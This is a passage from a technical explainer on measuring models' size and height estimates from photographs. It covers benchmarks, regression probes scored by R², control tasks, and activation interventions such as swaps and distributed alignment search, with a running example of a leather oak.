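| InternVL3.5-241B | 20.9% | 19.0% | 17.4 cm (with photograph) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.8% | 12.7% | 30.6 cm (with photograph) |

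ChatGPT 5.5 did better without the photographs than any of the open models did with them, but it may simply know more about the sizes of things. It's fairer to compare each model's scores with and without the photograph. The photograph added 6 points for Qwen3.5-397B and 10 for Qwen3-VL-235B, but most of their accurate answers came from what they knew about that kind of object. On a larger set of simpler pictures, each centred on one of nine kinds of object, the photograph helped more, raising Qwen3.5-397B's score from 30% to 44%.

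Large errors were fairly common. In the cluttered scenes, 7.6% of Qwen3.5-397B's answers were more than double the true size. The study did not test a leading commercial model on the photographs, and such a model might well do better.

### Enlarging, swapping and warping the picture

Meivar and colleagues then altered the photographs while keeping the wording and the unit fixed. In one test they greyed out everything except the object and either enlarged it to 1.4 times its size or shrank it to 0.6 times. A model that based its estimates on the size of the outline would give answers 1.4/0.6 ≈ 2.33 times as large for the enlarged version as for the shrunken one, but none did. Enlarging the object didn't change the typical answer of any of the 12 models. Shrinking it made five models less accurate, by 3 to 6 points, but only two of the 12 tended to give smaller answers.

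This steadiness is mostly sensible because an enlarged microwave on a grey background, like the outline of the oak, could be nearer to the camera. But a model that always gave the usual height of a microwave would be equally steady.

The effect was much larger when the researchers left only a different object from the scene visible and asked about the original one. Accuracy fell reliably in eight of the 12 models, and by about 20 points in Qwen3-VL-235B. So these models do use the picture, probably in large part to identify what kind of object it shows.

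Perspective seemed to matter little. To test it, the researchers bent the straight lines in each photograph by moving every point from its distance $r$ from the centre to

$$r' = r(1 + kr^2), \qquad k = \pm 0.15.$$

Only one model became reliably less accurate under both distortions. This is limited evidence that the other models are insensitive to perspective, because the distortion was mild. A point at $r = 1$ moves by 15%, but a point halfway out moves by less than 4%, and a person might not change their estimate either. Training three of the smaller models on thousands of measured objects improved their accuracy but didn't make them more sensitive to perspective.

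A bad answer is poor evidence that a model has no estimate. On the simpler set of objects, Qwen3.5-397B's answers were within 10% of the truth 30% of the time when it received no picture, but only 1% of the time when it received a plain grey rectangle with the same question. The model evidently had some idea how tall bottles and chairs usually are, but the rectangle kept it from using that knowledge in its answers.

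Extra text in the prompt can also make estimates less accurate. In *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, Grange and Glantz (2026) asked Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, to judge distances and sizes from frames of indoor video. They scored answers by mean relative accuracy, the share of ten tolerances, from 5% to 50%, that an answer meets. If an oak is 3 m tall and the model says 3.5 m, the error is about 17%, which meets the seven tolerances from 20% upwards and scores 0.7. For distances, the model averaged 0.46 with the frames and 0.29 without them. When they added the camera's technical settings to the prompt, which should help the model work out scale, the score fell to 0.17.

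The model did better on size, at 0.58. Giving it the best specialised 3D detector tested raised this only to 0.61, because purpose-built software also has trouble estimating size from ordinary pictures. The detector's measurement of an object's longest side was typically 14% off.

### When something in the picture has a known size

*Metric-Bench* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use objects of known size to estimate measurements in a photograph. Each question gave the measurements of several objects in a photograph of a room and asked for a measurement of another object. On questions about size, people scored 82 out of 100 for mean relative accuracy, compared with 42 for the open model Qwen3-VL-32B, 38 for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 35 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all questions, including those about distances and positions, the root-mean-square error was 0.27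 m for people and 0.78 m for GPT-5-mini.

Both commercial models are small models from 2025, so these scores don't show how well the best current models would do. Training a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 similar questions about other rooms raised its size score from 40 to 53.

The gap between people and models is still striking compared with the tape-measure test, where one person with the photographs barely beat ChatGPT without them. The comparison is rough because the tests use different scores and pictures. A possible explanation is that people gain a lot from a known length in the picture, while these models gain little. If so, a fence post might not correct a model's mistake about the oak, even though the post provides the information needed.

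### A range instead of a number

A good estimate should come with a sensible margin of error. *UniMetric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked Seed1.8, a vision-language model from ByteDance, for the lowest and highest plausible heights of objects marked in photographs. For one car, it gave 1.5 to 1.7 m because it classified the car as a compact crossover.

The researchers checked the ranges against measured heights. They multiplied each true height by 0.3 and used the model's ranges to work out what factor would restore it. A 5% error in that factor means a 5% error in the implied height. With a single range, the average error was between 4.5% and 7.2%, depending on the set of pictures. Combining up to 50 ranges from the same scene reduced it to between 1.1% and 2.2%. If the errors had been independent, averaging 50 of them would have reduced the error about sevenfold ($\sqrt{50} \approx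 7$), but it fell only three- to fivefold. Some scenes had fewer than 50 observations, and many observations were repeats of the same object, where the model may well have repeated its mistake, so asking about one oak 50 times would probably help even less.

These figures are much better than those for household objects, but the task was easier. Cars and adults vary little in height, and the prompt named the category and told the model to rely on the category and visible subtype, not the object's size in the picture. The ranges therefore describe categories, or at best subtypes, rather than individual objects. The small average error also doesn't show that the ranges are wide enough to reflect the model's uncertainty, because narrow ranges could often miss the true height by a small amount. Checking this would require counting how often the true height falls inside the range.

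Asking for a range could help separate what a model knows about leather oaks in general from what it estimates about the one in a photograph. A researcher could photograph two leather oaks, one 1 m tall and one 3 m tall, beside the same fence post and ask the model for a range for each. A model that gives "1 to 3 m" for both is describing leather oaks in general. It may also have called the plant a bush because leather oaks are usually short, without estimating the height of the one in the photograph. The species' usual height would then explain its answer, and the researcher would have to find and change that value.

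## Can a height be read from a model's activations?

The height a model states depends partly on how somebody asks for it. A regression probe avoids this problem by predicting the height from the activations.

Suppose a researcher has photographs of 2,000 plants and has measured each plant with a tape. She runs the model on each photograph and records the activations at one layer and one token. (A token is a word fragment or a patch of an image, whichever the model takes in as a unit.) In a fairly small model this gives her a list $a$ of about 4,000 numbers per photograph. She sets 400 photographs aside and uses the other 1,600 to find a list of weights $w$, one for each activation, and a constant $b$, so that

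$$f(a) = w \cdot a + b$$

comes as close as possible to the measured heights. Then she fixes the weights and tests the probe on the 400 plants it has not seen. The model itself stays the same throughout. She would usually train a separate probe for each layer and choose between the layers with a third set of photographs, because picking whichever layer happened to do best in the test would exaggerate the result.

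### Fitting the probe

Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors on the training photographs. With 4,000 weights and only 1,600 photographs, it can usually match every training height exactly, even if the heights were made up. Such a probe is likely to do badly on new plants.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, so that it minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot a_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

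where $y_i$ is the height of plant $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose two activations were equal in every training photograph, and both equalled the height in metres. The weights (0.5, 0.5) would fit perfectly, but so would (101, −100). If a new photograph then gave activations of 3.0 and 2.9, the first pair of weights would predict 2.95 m and the second 13 m. Ridge regression picks weights close to the first pair, whose squares add up to 0.5, over the second, whose squares add up to 20,201.

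Partial least squares reduces the activations to a few scores, then fits the heights to those scores by ordinary least squares. To compute the first score for each photograph, it weights each activation in proportion to how strongly that activation varies together with height, and adds up the weighted activations. It then removes what that score accounts for, builds the next score from the remainder, and repeats. Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui used this method in 2024 to read properties such as birth year and population from language models, but their result for elevation was weak.

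### Scoring the probe

The usual score is $R^2$, which compares the probe's squared errors with those of somebody who always guesses the average height:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - f(a_i))^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

If four test plants are 1, 2, 4 and 5 m tall, their average height is 3 m. Always guessing 3 m gives squared errors of 4, 1, 1 and 4, which total 10. If a probe predicts 1.5, 2, 3 and 5.5 m, its squared errors total 1.5, so its $R^2$ is 1 − 1.5/10 = 0.85. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0.

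Researchers usually train probes to predict the logarithm of a height rather than the height itself. With squared error in metres, overestimating a 60 m redwood by 6 m counts 36 times as much as overestimating a 2 m bush by 1 m, although the first error is only 10% and the second is 50%. On a logarithmic scale, errors of the same ratio count equally, so the bush error counts about 18 times as much as the redwood error. With base-2 logarithms, an error of one unit means the prediction is off by a factor of two.

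### Lengths, sizes and depths

*Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?* (Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) is one of the studies closest to probing for height, and it used only text. The researchers put nouns into sentences such as "The X is big", ran the sentences through early language models such as Google's BERT, and trained linear probes to predict each noun's length, mass and price. Their labels came from measurements that other researchers had collected from the web, in which "length" could also mean width or height.

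They divided lengths into 12 ranges, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. A regression probe on BERT, trained on the logarithm of each noun's median length, found the right range for 24% of nouns, no better than a guess that ignored the activations. A probe trained to predict how likely each range was for a noun did much better. It was right for 42% of nouns, compared with about 57% for guesses drawn from each noun's true distribution of lengths. The activations evidently contained information about length, but a single number per noun was too poor a label for the probe to find it. One reason is that nouns are ambiguous. The lengths for "runner" had two peaks, one for strips of cloth and one for the distances people run in races.

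The regression probe was better at comparing pairs, such as whether a person weighs more than a fox. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on BERT, it matched human judgements 71% of the time, compared with 49% for the other probe. A probe may therefore rank things roughly by size even when its size estimates are poor.

Researchers can also order things by size without any measurements. In semantic projection, they subtract the vector (list of numbers) for a word like "small" from the vector for a word like "large", then see how far along the resulting direction each object falls. This gives the order of the objects but not their sizes in metres. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that Gabriel Grand and colleagues used this method in 2022 to recover people's ratings of size, danger and temperature.

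More recently, *How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also used people's ratings of size. It trained probes to sort words into big and small, using ratings that cover abstract words too ("love" is big and "hush" is small). On words for concrete things, the probes' accuracy ranged from 51% to 75% depending on the model, where guessing gives 50%. Training the models on pictures raised accuracy in six of the seven pairs of models compared, though often by only a point or two.

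For photographs, the closest results concern depth, the distance from the camera. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that uses the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts pictures, to predict which of two objects is nearer. The probe was right more than 97% of the time in computer-generated scenes at every layer of the language model after the input, and between 83% and 92% of the time in real photographs. The researchers trained it on pairs in which neither an object's apparent size nor its vertical position in the frame predicted the answer.

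In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) trained probes to read where each object stood on the ground, not just the objects' order. The scenes contained simple shapes such as cubes and cones, and he chose sizes independently of shapes, so an object's shape gave no clue to its size. In two Qwen3-VL models, the probe located objects about as well as a predictor given exact measurements of the picture, such as where each object touched the ground. This does not show whether the models had inferred the layout of the scene or only encoded the picture precisely.

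A model needs depth to turn the size of an object's outline into a height. A probe for height itself would need measured objects, and Meivar and colleagues have published a suitable set of over 10,000 questions about the dimensions of everyday things in photographs. The probe would be informative only if it predicted height more accurately than a guess based on the kind of object.

### Places, dates and numbers

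The best-known evidence that probes can read quantities comes from work on geography and history. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of places and historical figures, and trained ridge probes on the activations at the last token of each name. Barenholtz reports that the probes' $R^2$ was 0.88 to 0.91 for latitude and longitude and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. He repeated both experiments with the smallest Llama-2 model and got almost the same scores. Half of his predictions of the year of death were within 95 years of the correct year, over a range of nearly 2,800 years.

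Models also represent the values of numbers they read. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave three models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits and trained ridge probes to read the base-2 logarithm of each number. $R^2$ was high at every layer, and small neural networks did no better as probes than straight-line ones. But fewer than half of the readings were within 1% of the true number at any layer. (The values also remained readable at later words in the question, where the model did not seem to use them.)

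The $R^2$ is high in large part because the numbers span an enormous range. If they were spread evenly within each length, a probe with a typical error of a factor of two would still score about 0.99. The same probe would score −0.33 if its errors were as large on plants with heights spread evenly on the logarithmic scale between 1 and 8 m. An $R^2$ from one range is therefore weak evidence of how precise a probe would be on another.

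Numbers are harder to read from a model's activations when they appear in real text than in invented problems. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) got an $R^2$ above 0.998 for numbers in artificial questions given to Mistral-7B, but 0.51 for numbers in scientific papers, where half of the readings were off by more than 19%. A probe trained on ordinary decimals scored only 0.56 on numbers in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10², and one trained on scientific notation scored 0.34 on decimals. A probe trained on heights in one format might therefore misread them in another, even if the model understood both.

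The digits a number is written with may interfere as well. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate how similar pairs of numbers were. The ratings depended mostly on numerical distance, but also on how many digits must change to turn one number into the other. Measured by digit changes, 331 is closer to 231 than to 357.

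All this concerns numbers that appear in the text, such as the 3 in "the oak is 3 m tall". A model given a photograph of the oak has to work out the height, and may well represent the result differently.

### When a quantity lies on a curve

A straight-line probe works best if a model represents increasing heights along a straight line in the space of activations. Suppose instead that the model had two activations and placed heights from 0 to 8 m evenly around half a circle. The best straight-line probe would still have an $R^2$ of about 0.99, but its predictions would be too close together near each end of the range. It would predict about 0.8 m for a plant of almost no height and 1.0 m for a plant of 1 m. If the heights went around the whole circle, so that 0 m and 8 m met, $R^2$ would fall to about 0.6 and the probe would predict 4 m for both the shortest and the tallest plants.

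*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) puts the loss in general terms. A linear probe can use only the straight distance between two points on a curve (the chord) and not the distance along it. For points a distance $r$ apart along a circle of radius $R$, the ratio between the two is

$$\frac{\text{chord}}{\text{arc}} = \frac{\sin(r/2R)}{r/2R},$$

which is about 0.90 for a quarter of a circle and 0.64 for half.

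*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) reports something like the full circle in the activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B as it adds three-digit numbers. A straight-line probe failed at every layer to read the first digit of the answer just before the model wrote it. A probe that projects the activations onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle, like the hour on a clock face, was right about 92% of the time in the last layers. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, who read the approximate size of whole numbers, not their digits.

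*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent numbers as a combination of waves of different lengths. This is similar to a clock, where the hour hand shows the rough time and the minute hand adds detail. Probes that assumed this wave shape recovered the exact number in over 90% of cases at most layers of six models, even for numbers the probes had not been trained on. Probes trained on bare arithmetic did poorly on ordinary sentences, while those trained on ordinary sentences worked on both.

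Other quantities also seem to have curved representations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) gives temperature as one example, and *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that the size of a number takes up four or five dimensions, with the strongest direction accounting for only 40 to 62% of the variation.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) proposes a probe for such cases. An ordinary probe fits weights that predict the value $z$, such as a year. Modell's probe fits both the weights and a smooth function $f$, so that $w \cdot a + b$ predicts $f(z)$, and then repeats the process to find further functions unrelated to those it already has. Modell tried it on the release dates of about 29,500 songs, films and books in Llama-2-7B. The function it could predict best was almost the year itself, so an ordinary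 ridge probe would have read the date about as well. The other functions roughly separated one decade from another, which is structure the ridge probe missed. For places in the United States, the new method found a function that it could predict better than either latitude or longitude, and others that picked out individual states.

For height, such a function might rise steeply around 4 m and be nearly flat elsewhere if a model mainly distinguished plants tall enough to be trees from shorter ones. An ordinary probe would give an imprecise height in metres and could miss the distinction that mattered for the answer. Modell's method may need tens of thousands of examples for a large model, however. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a simpler alternative, which is to train separate linear probes for different values and interpolate between them, so that probes for 300 and 400 can also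 be used for 350.

### Height or species?

The main objection to all these results is that a probe may read something that is only correlated with the feature. Suppose the test plants are three leather oaks of 1, 2 and 3 m and three redwoods of 50, 60 and 70 m. A probe that detected only the species, and predicted 2 m for every leather oak and 60 m for every redwood, would have an $R^2$ of 0.96, but it wouldn't help explain why the model called one particular leather oak a bush.

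The probe may also learn the answers itself. To check this, researchers can shuffle the labels so that each photograph gets the height of some other plant. A probe that still did well would be finding patterns that have nothing to do with height. *How Much is Left?* (2026) used this control on a probe that reads how much more text a model will write. The probe did far worse with shuffled labels, as it should. But a simple predictor that used only the length and words of the prompt achieved about half of the probe's improvement over a constant guess. Shuffling breaks the labels' link with species as well as with height, so passing this test does not show which of them the probe was reading.

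John Hewitt and Percy Liang's control tasks, from 2019, are a more demanding test that uses consistent but meaningless labels. For plants, every leather oak might be labeled 40 m and every redwood 3 m. If a probe learns these false heights as well as the real ones, and applies them correctly to new photographs of the same species, then knowing the species was enough to predict the heights. The gap between the real and control scores is the probe's selectivity. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that with thousands of activations, even linear probes can do well on random labels.

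A probe might also calculate the height itself, for example from the size of the outline and the distance. Sun and colleagues' probes could read the correct sum of two numbers even when the model got it wrong, so the probes might have been doing the addition. But the two numbers were already readable at layer 5, with 88 to 100% accuracy for each digit, while the sum became readable only much later. Probes that were adding the numbers should have been able to read the sum at layer 5. A height probe would pass the same test if it failed at layers where the size of the outline and the distance were both readable and succeeded only at later ones.

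Barenholtz has made the strongest case that correlates explain much of what probes find. He replaced the activations of language models with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near, and represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. This procedure doesn't work out where a place is, yet on Gurnee and Tegmark's data it gave an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Word associations can help explain this, since names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and names of western ones to words such as "ucla". Likewise, a probe could predict a plant's height from how close its word vector is to those of words such as "timber" and "hedge".

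He also tried vectors that give each Wikipedia article its own fixed list. For the places and people that have one, the results were:

| Source of the numbers | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error | $R^2$, year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
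| Pythia-2.8B (language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B (language model) | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, which have to identify each place or person from the name alone. Llama-2-7B was still much more precise about places. But most of the variation in these datasets lies between countries and between centuries, so giving every place the average coordinates of its country would score 0.96 or more. Within a country, Llama-2-7B's predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at only about 0.36, and within a century its predicted years of death correlated with the true ones at 0.12. Barenholtz concludes that a successful probe isn't enough to show that language models have an internal map, but doesn't conclude that they lack one.

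The corresponding test for height is to remove each species' average and see whether the probe can still tell a short leather oak from a tall one. Zhang and colleagues' probes could not have passed this test, because their inputs were only nouns. Modell's method also has trouble here, because it assumes that the feature varies independently of everything else the model represents. In ordinary photographs, height and species are correlated.

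Researchers can also test a probe on kinds of object left out of its training. The depth probe in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* scored 84.4% on photographs with combinations of objects it had not seen together, compared with 84.5% overall. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* found that a probe for how deeply brackets were nested in a text had relied on particular bracket characters and failed on new ones. Barenholtz held out one continent at a time, and every probe did worse than guessing the average. When he held out periods of history, the probe on Llama-2-7B had an $R^2$ of 0.19. These tests were unusually hard because leaving out a continent or century also removes a whole range of values from the training. Someone who trained a height probe on oaks and maples could avoid this problem by testing it on cacti of similar heights.

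A model has to infer the height of something in a photograph from clues, so even a probe that passes these tests relies on correlates in a sense. The important question is whether the model combines the clues into one estimate that a single probe can read, whichever clue was available. To check this, a researcher could train the probe on plants beside fence posts and test it on plants beside people.

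Text allows a stricter test. The oak is 8 m tall in "The oak is twice as tall as the 4 m fence" and 2 m tall in "The 4 m fence is twice as tall as the oak". Both sentences contain the same words, so the averaged word vectors, the species and the only number are identical for both. A linear probe that reads both heights correctly across many such pairs must be using something the model computed.

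## Does the model use the value that is read out?

A model may compute a height without using it in its answer. Suppose a model recognises a leather oak by its leaves, and from the species it separately derives a height estimate of 2 m and the answer "bush". A probe would read 2 m, and across many photographs low readings would correlate with the answer "bush", but changing the estimate to 6 m would not change the answer. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) describes the same problem in brain research, where a hidden common cause can make one signal predict a response that it does not produce. Conversely, if a plant's apparent distance affects the answer only through its estimated height, knowing the distance doesn't help predict the answer once the height is known. Someone who looked only at predictions might then conclude that distance doesn't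 matter.

### Counting squares

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches of both kinds in a vision transformer they trained to count black squares and rectangles from one to ten. It learned to do this perfectly. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a list of activations for each. An extra token, called the class token, gathers information from the patches and gives the final answer.

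Researchers ran the network on an image with two objects and on the same image with one object removed. They then copied one token's activations at one layer from the two-object run into the one-object run, and checked whether the answer changed from 1 to 2. They also trained probes to read the total count from the same kinds of token.

In the last layers, probes read the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches from one image to another did not change the answer. By the middle layers, probes could read the count equally well from the class token, but copying that token changed the answer only in the last layers. Probes did poorly on the object patches in the middle layers, yet copying them there changed the answer, even when the patch showed an object present in both images.

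Huang and Chang tentatively attribute their result to timing. By the last layers, the class token has stopped collecting information from the patches, so a count stored there comes too late to matter. In the middle layers, the network is still writing to the class token and may overwrite the researchers' change. An intervention that has no effect is weak evidence that the model ignores a value, because later layers may restore the original.

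The researchers tested only one small network, on 20 pairs of artificial images. Copying activations also gave imprecise control over the answer. When the source image had three objects and the other had only a rectangle, copying the rectangle's activations raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

### Steps, swaps and distributed alignment search

The simplest intervention, used in the toy case, adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. The researcher has to choose the multiple, and a large one can produce activations that never occur in ordinary use.

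A swap takes the size of the step from a second input. The researcher runs the model on a 2 m plant (the base) and a 4 m plant (the source), and gives the base the source's value along a direction $v$ of length one:

$$a_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot a_{\text{source}} - v \cdot a_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

In the toy case, $v$ was (0.6, 0.8) and the base, the 2 m plant, had activations (2, 1). If the source has activations (0, 5), its height is 4 m, and the swap changes the base's activations to (3.2, 2.6). The swap changes nothing at right angles to $v$, so if $v$ represents only height, the base plant keeps its leaves and species.

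Both methods first need a direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by starting with a random direction and performing swaps on many pairs of inputs. It measures how far the outputs are from what they should be if the value had really changed, adjusts the direction to reduce that error, and repeats. It never checks how well the value can be read from the direction.

### Karl Popper's year of birth

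In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) tested whether moving a model's activations along a direction changes the number it states. For each of six properties, they took 1,000 well-known people or places from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Meta's Llama 2 13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?". They recorded the activations at the last token of the name, about a third of the way through the network, and used partial least squares to predict the value the model stated from them. Predicting the stated value rather than the true one is sensible for explaining an answer, since the model may be wrong about the year.

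With seven component scores, $R^2$ for birth year was 0.91. It was at least 0.79 for every property except elevation, where it was 0.43. (Elevation here is a place's altitude above sea level, as in "How high is Sondrio?", so it is only a relative of the height of a plant.)

Heinzerling and Inui moved the activations along each component's direction in 80 steps, covering the range seen in training. They did this for 100 new people or places per property. They edited five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens at once, because later layers can undo a smaller edit.

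The unedited model correctly gave Popper's birth year as 1902. Moving up along the first component produced 1929, 1932 and eventually 1941. Moving down produced 1887 and 1882, then jumped to 1619 and back to 1888. The fifth component worked better, giving years from 1880 to 2012 in nearly perfect order, even though the first component was the one most closely related to birth year.

The score was the rank correlation between the step size and the stated number, which is 1 when the two always rise together. It averaged 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude.

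A rank correlation does not measure how far the number moves. When asked for the population of Zittau, a German town, the unedited model said 40,000. The first step up raised the answer to 10 million, and the largest steps raised it to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth. The correlation was still 0.98. An edit that changed the oak's height from 2 m to 500 m could produce an equally high correlation.

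### Side effects

Heinzerling and Inui also measured side effects by making an edit for one property and asking the model about another. In the 13B model, the average rank correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for other properties. In the 7B model, it was 0.65 and 0.53, so an edit affected answers about other properties almost as consistently as answers about the intended one.

Some side effects are appropriate. Birth-year edits also shifted the stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68, and people born later usually die later. But the averages also include pairs such as birth year and longitude, which have no such link. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the 7B model may have a general scale from small to large, which it converts to years, people or metres depending on the context, while the 13B model combines such a scale with more specific ones. If so, editing along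 a direction found from plant heights might make the model treat the plant as bigger in every respect, including trunk diameter.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, looked for side effects in the activations instead of the answers. After each edit, they used separately trained probes to check whether the edited property had its new value (completeness) and whether another property had kept its old one (selectivity). They tested six methods on Google's BERT. Each edit was meant to change whether the subject of a sentence was represented as singular or plural, without changing this for another noun. Every method had a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity, and none was reliable at every layer.

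Methods that set a property to a new value were much more reliable than methods that erased it. This favours testing for use by setting the believed height to 4 m, rather than by blurring it as Harding proposed. But grammatical number has only two values, so setting a height precisely may be harder.

### Born before Messi?

A model might also use a value to compare two things. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested this with yes-or-no questions, such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. They kept only people and places whose birth year, year of death or latitude Llama 3 8B had learned. They fitted partial least squares to the activations at each name, with an $R^2$ above 0.8 for all three properties. Then they shifted the activations at the second name along the first component.

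For birth and death years, this flipped clearly more answers than pushing the name along a random direction. For latitude the difference was small, perhaps because the model got only 56% of those comparisons right even with the best wording. The effect disappeared after roughly the first half of the layers. Tests on birth years in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results.

This result comes closest to changing "bush" into "tree", because the direction concerned a number and the answer was a category. But El-Shangiti and colleagues counted flips both from "no" to "yes" and from "yes" to "no". A push that makes Messi's birth later should only change "no" to "yes" when the question is whether Cristiano was born first. They also fitted the direction to activations from comparison questions, so the experiment does not show that the same direction would change the year the model states.

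### Why an accurate probe can fail to change the answer

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) explains how a probe can read a value very well and still be useless for changing it. This happens because of directions along which the activations hardly vary.

Their argument rotates the axes of activation space so that the coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. The probe's weight for each axis then doesn't depend on the others. For plant $i$, let $z_i$ be the coordinate along one axis and $y_i$ the height, both measured from their averages. For a single axis with weight $w$, the quantity that ridge regression minimises reduces to

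$$\sum_i (w z_i - y_i)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\left(\sum_i z_i^2 + \lambda\right) = \sum_i z_i y_i$. Dividing both sides by the number of plants, $n$, gives

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}(z, y)}{\text{var}(z) + \lambda/n}.$$

Ordinary least squares is the case where $\lambda$ is 0. In a finite sample, even a direction unrelated to height has some covariance with it by chance, typically about $\sigma_z \sigma_y / \sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations. Without the penalty, the direction's weight is about $\sigma_y / (\sigma_z \sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as $\sigma_z$ approaches 0.

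Suppose there are 10,000 plants whose heights have a standard deviation of 2 m, and compare two directions:

| | A direction the model uses | A nearly constant direction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2 | 0.001 |
| Covariance with height | 2 | 0.00002 (chance) |
| Weight when λ = 0 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Weight when λ = 100 | 0.499 | 0.002 |

Without the penalty, the nearly constant direction gets 40 times the weight of the useful one. This barely harms the readings, adding only about 2 cm to a typical one (20 × 0.001). But the probe points almost entirely along the nearly constant direction, so raising the reading by 1 m along the probe's direction would move the activations by only 0.001 along the direction the model uses, too little to affect the answer. With λ at 100, the same change in the reading would move them by 2, or one standard deviation.

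Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with the names of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. They gave the model a name followed by "was born in 19" and calculated the expected decade from the probabilities of the next digit. They then swapped values between people and measured the squared difference, in decades, between the model's expected decade and the source's. The $R^2$ values in the table follow from their reading errors on the fitting data.

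| Direction | $R^2$ when reading birth year | Error after swaps | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.93 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge | 0.75 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.31 | 6.4 | 0° |

Intervening with the most accurate probe, ordinary least squares, left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention, so it had no useful effect on the answer. With a fifth of the people held out, its $R^2$ fell to about 0.62, compared with 0.72 for ridge. That drop is a warning, but a researcher who had tried only ordinary least squares might well have been satisfied with 0.62.

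Testing on new data did not reveal the problem at all in their other experiment, which used a tiny transformer trained on sequences from a known random process. The unpenalised probe's squared error on new sequences was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, yet moving activations along the unpenalised probe's direction had almost no effect. A single direction with almost no variance accounted for 91.5% of that probe's squared weight.

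Ridge regression favours directions that vary a lot, but it gives little weight to those unrelated to the value being predicted. In Llama 2, the direction with the largest variance (25,570) had little to do with birth year, and the best ridge probe largely ignored it. The variance along the probe's own direction was 3.8. Even with a very large λ, an unrelated direction gets almost no weight, because the weights become proportional to the directions' covariances with the predicted value.

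It is better to choose the ridge penalty λ by how well the probe changes the model's output. Gurnee and Tegmark chose theirs by how well the probe read new examples, which can favour too small a penalty. In Llama 2, the ridge direction moved closer to the DAS direction as λ grew, then further away.

The evidence is still limited to one language model and one property. Even the best method, DAS, gave only partial control. The typical gap between the model's decade and the source's, after taking square roots, was 3.7 decades with no intervention, 2.7 with ridge and 2.5 with DAS. Emneby and colleagues also chose λ using swaps on the same people they used for the final score, which probably makes ridge look slightly better than it is. Their mathematics explains why ordinary least squares goes wrong, but doesn't guarantee that ridge regression will find the direction the model uses.

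### Weak reading with strong steering

Elevation showed the opposite pattern in Heinzerling and Inui's experiment. The probe read elevation poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.43, but edits moved the stated elevation more consistently than they moved birth year. An $R^2$ of 0.43 means the typical error is about 75% of the standard deviation. For plant heights with a standard deviation of 1 m, the probe would typically be off by 75 cm, compared with 30 cm for an $R^2$ of 0.91.

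A direction can give good control over a model and still give poor readings. In Emneby and colleagues' experiment, the DAS direction for birth year gave the best control and the worst readings. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Qwen3-VL-8B, where a direction with a very strong effect under intervention distinguished navigation problems from Boolean logic problems only 54% of the time, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions.

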